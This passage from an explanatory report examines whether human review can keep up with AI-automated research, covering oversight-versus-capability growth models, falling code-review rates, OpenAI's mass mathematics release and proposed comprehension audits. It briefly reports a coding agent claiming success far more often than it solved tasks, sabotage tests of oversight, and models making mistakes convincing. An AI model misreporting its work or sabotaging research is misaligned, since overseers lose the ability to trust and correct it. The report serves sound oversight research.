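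*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a test of the right kind on a related problem. AI judges estimated the capabilities of models released up to half a year after those used to set up the method. Errors grew with the capability gap for every method except pairwise judging, where they stayed about level in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. But judges that predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, underestimated those models even with pairwise judging. So a relation can hold across a wide gap and still fail when developers start training models in a new way.

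*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to analyse how fast errors shrink as the amount of data grows. The student's errors cannot shrink at a faster rate than the teacher's if the teacher is already tuned as well as possible, but sometimes can if the teacher is badly tuned. This is another reason for caution, because a relation measured with one kind of teacher may give the wrong slope for another, and human supervisors are a very different kind of teacher.

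*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people. To be useful, any relation they fit from those tests has to extend to stronger models, where its predictions are hardest to check.

### Capability and oversight growing at different rates

All these experiments compare models at fixed levels of ability. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, include a theoretical model in which capability, *A*, and oversight ability, *S*, both grow over time. AI systems do all the research, and a fixed share θ of their labour goes to oversight:

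d*A*/d*t* = *c* *A*^(1−β) × ((1 − θ)*kA*)^λ

d*S*/d*t* = *c*ₛ *S*^(1−βₛ) × (θ*kA*)^λₛ

Here *k* converts capability into research labour, and *c* and *c*ₛ set the speed. The exponent λ describes how strongly progress responds to extra labour, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. λₛ and βₛ are the corresponding parameters for oversight.

The model assumes that λ is greater than β, which makes capability infinite at a finite time, a sign that the equations have stopped being realistic. As that time approaches, the ratio *S*/*A* falls to zero if λₛ − βₛ is less than λ − β, and grows without limit if it is greater. The fixed share θ affects the final ratio only when the two differences are equal.

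For illustration, Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier work, a difference of 0.39. If oversight had λₛ = 1.0 and βₛ = 0.8, its difference would be 0.2. Oversight would then improve without limit but keep falling further behind capability, whether it received 10% or 90% of the labour.

Slowing capability growth does not necessarily fix this. In another of their examples, capability grows only exponentially and the share going to oversight rises towards 100%, but the ratio still falls to zero because new oversight ideas very quickly become harder to find.

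Li and colleagues caution that using *S*/*A* as a measure of adequate oversight is an assumption that their theorem does not prove. They add that their results do not show that safety spending is useless, since it can change how long oversight stays above a required level even if the eventual trend is the same. They recommend measuring the exponents for oversight research. PGR and error-detection rates do not measure these exponents, because neither shows how oversight improves with more labour.

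The amount of oversight needed also depends on the task. *S*/*A* could fall to zero without any loss of reliability where a program can check formal proofs, but the same fall could be a serious problem for work that a person has to understand before approving it.

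## Whether people can still check the volume of AI research work

Skilled evaluators can still fail because they run out of time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that AI could produce more work than people can oversee long before it produces work that experts cannot understand.

The review hours a team needs each week equal the number of outputs multiplied by the hours spent reviewing each one. Suppose ten experts each have 10 hours a week for review, which gives the team 100 hours. They can spend two hours on each of 40 outputs and have 20 hours left. If AI agents triple the number of outputs to 120, spending two hours on each would take 240 hours. The experts can then review 50 outputs for two hours each and accept the other 70 without review, or spend 50 minutes on each of the 120.

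The table assumes that one output in ten is faulty, that a two-hour review catches 80% of faulty outputs, and that a 50-minute review catches 40%.

| Per week | 40 outputs, 2 hours each | 120 outputs, 50 reviewed for 2 hours | 120 outputs, 50 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours used | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty outputs | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Caught | 3.2 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Missed | 0.8 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Share of faulty outputs accepted | 20% | 67% | 60% |

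Output has tripled and missed faults have risen about ninefold, even though the experts are as skilled as before. Skimming everything works better than reviewing a sample only if a 50-minute skim catches more than a third of the faults, so a team needs to know how its accuracy changes with review time. The calculation also treats the experts as interchangeable, which makes it optimistic for specialised work.

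### More code and fewer comments

Public software projects show signs that the growing volume of code is straining review. *Comprehension Audits* examined projects run by AI developers and by larger organisations with AI work, covering 54,000 to 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their 2024 level on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on other changes.

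Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. This is a rough estimate because the code and comment figures come from different subsets of the data.

The share of changes that another person reviewed held up better. It stayed at about 80% where there was no trace of AI use. Where there was a trace, the share was typically 8 points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. For accounts that submit very large numbers of changes with automated tools, the share fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

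Fewer comments could also mean that the code had fewer faults. The data cannot rule this out, because nobody knows how many faults were in the code under review.

### What laboratories report about human involvement

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

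The 88% figure counts the changes in which people took part, but a person can take part without reading any code, for example by telling an agent that a test failed. *Comprehension Audits* makes the same objection to published intervention rates, which do not separate people who understand the code from people who react to its results. Two laboratories could each produce 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and both report 88% even if people caught 40 of the faults at one and 5 at the other.

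OpenAI's figures measure the agents' performance, but not how many of the agents' failures reviewers notice. At a success rate of 46%, the agents fail 54 of every 100 tasks. Reviewers' mistakes could also inflate the success rate. If 40% of the outputs were right, and whoever marked them accepted all of those and a tenth of the wrong ones, the measured rate would be 46%.

An agent may submit work that is incorrect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes tests of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

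Some AI lab staff say they no longer read much of what the models write. *Comprehension Audits* quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher it quotes says staff have little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read another's output. These remarks show that people can direct research without inspecting it, but they don't show how common this is.

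*Comprehension Audits* also states that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. An OpenAI announcement, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024), comes close to an exception. It said the company was beginning to give the people who rate answers for RLHF help from models that criticise code, but it reported no results from regular use. Laboratories do have models review code automatically, though that alone does not show that the reviews help people catch more mistakes.

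### What people can check in the work of research agents

More review time does not help if the evidence of an error is missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 24 automated research systems had made public. While 83% had released code, only 38% had released the random seeds or run records that a reviewer would need to reproduce a result, and only 38% reported any method for checking that a finding was new. Ding and colleagues call this shortage of evidence the verification gap.

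The missing records matter most when an agent has made many attempts. Suppose it tests a useless method 20 times, and each test has a 5% chance of looking like a success. The chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reviewer can spot the problem by looking at all 20 runs, but probably not from the best run and its code alone. A made-up citation is easier to catch because anyone with the finished paper can look it up.

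Nine of the systems ran a complete research loop without people. In seven, the loop consisted of mechanical re-runs, and in an eighth, the developers' claim of success had no outside check. Only CAMEO, a 2020 system that predates language-model agents, had external validation inside the loop. The people who classified the systems agreed less often about autonomy and novelty checks than about released files, so these counts and the novelty figure are less certain than the figures for code and run records.

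The survey also describes A-Lab, a robotic laboratory reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned whether it had identified them reliably. They could examine measurements of a physical sample instead of relying only on the system's own account. The survey's percentages show where reviewers lack such evidence, but not how often reviewers who have it catch errors.

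### The October 2026 mathematics release

Mathematics has unusually clear standards of correctness, but people still could not keep up when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems on October 6. The company had begun training the model behind them on August 28. By September 21, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

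*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. It counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

Computers did most of the early checking. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of 719 papers (about 42%) in Lean. The total had presumably fallen from 722 because OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error. Leech and colleagues report that by October 10 the company had also repaired 14 others, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

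Those 17 papers are 2.4% of the release. That figure would be an error rate only if someone had examined all 722, so the true share with faults may be higher. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs a day after the release. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. The release included a computer-checked proof of the conjecture. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and claims scattered throughout.

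Another mathematician had a similar experience with a paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin", according to Melissa Lee of Monash University (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). Poor writing makes each paper take longer to read, even for the best-qualified readers. Kirchner and colleagues found the same effect on a small scale when they trained a model only for correct answers.

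OpenAI arranged more human checking when it had fewer results. In May 2026, one of its models solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper. When OpenAI published ten results in August, it labelled them "agent-reviewed" in its files.

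OpenAI's October announcement gives the computing time per result but not the hours of human review. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to check a paper, or two hours to check that a formal statement expresses the intended problem.

| Method | Hours | Years for one person at 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 719 papers | 28,760 | 14.4 |
| Read 419 papers and check 300 formal statements | 17,360 | 8.7 |

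Under these assumptions, formal proofs reduce the work of checking by about 40%, and nearly all the remaining work is on papers without them. Many mathematicians can share this work, but only a few may know any one topic well enough to check papers on it.

The effort needed to check a paper also varies greatly. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which determines how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that earlier mathematicians could not exclude. Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard library definition, and that someone outside OpenAI had already repeated the computer check. Another paper, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, is only 62 pages long but relies on two other new results from the release. Nobody had confirmed those results by October 10, so anyone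 who checks the paper has to check them too.

This breaks a norm that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) set out a week before the release. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take responsibility for it. With AI-generated proofs, the person who wrote the prompt may be unable to do any of these. Later that month, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the libraries of definitions. It also acknowledges that its recommended changes might temporarily increase faculty workload.

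### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits* (October 2026) proposes testing whether the people responsible for AI research work understand it. Auditors would select some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of weak review. A contribution could be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained, and could include hundreds of agent runs.

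The responsible staff would then attend a meeting at short notice, much like a thesis defence. They could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one of them would have to show the required understanding:

- They would need thorough knowledge of the design, how the software behaves, and the process and decisions behind the work.
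- They would need good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results.
- They would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field in general understands.

The grade would be a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. One critical gap in knowledge would mean failure. A failure would stop work on the contribution and block the release, even internally, of any system that depends on it until the staff fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release systems and require it to withdraw affected releases.

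If a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail and 90 if only 5% would. A clean record therefore gives only weak reassurance, since 17 passes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 16%.

No laboratory has tried these audits, and the proposed first trial would not require the laboratory to stop anything. Auditors would also have to tell real understanding from a good explanation given afterwards. This is hard because people can readily explain choices they never made, as they did in Wu's experiment with swapped answers. Under the proposal, auditors would look for evidence that staff understood the work when they approved it, and would treat missing documentation as a warning sign.

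Staff could pass an audit fairly and still miss mistakes. An engineer might explain a training method perfectly but have missed a wrong number in the code. The audits test a condition for competent review, so a laboratory would have to measure separately whether reviewers catch mistakes.

### How to tell whether review is failing

Review time per output is the easiest measurement to collect. If it falls while outputs stay the same size and difficulty, reviewers may be skimming, although better tools could also make them faster. To find out which, a laboratory could have experts re-examine a random sample of accepted outputs with no time limit. The faults that only these experts find would show what the first reviewers missed for lack of time.

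Laboratories can also count defects found after approval. *Comprehension Audits* cites a proposal by Chan and colleagues to record how many defects appear, how serious they are, how long they took to find, and how much human and automated review the work had received. These figures arrive late, and a low count may only mean that nobody has looked for defects.

Planting errors gives a faster answer, because the experimenter knows what reviewers should find. Chan and colleagues propose a version where an AI system tries to sabotage research and the organisation checks whether its usual oversight detects the sabotage.

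The test needs enough errors to be informative. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 items has only two defective ones, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defective items, one miss changes it by 2.5 points. Even then, a team that catches 36 of the 40 could have a true detection rate from about 76% to 97%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones models make, so real mistakes that earlier reviewers missed are better test material.

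Two reviewers working independently can estimate how many errors they missed, without anyone planting errors. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, which suggests that her 15 are about half of all the errors, or about 30 in total. Together they found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as may happen when a model has learned to make its mistakes convincing.
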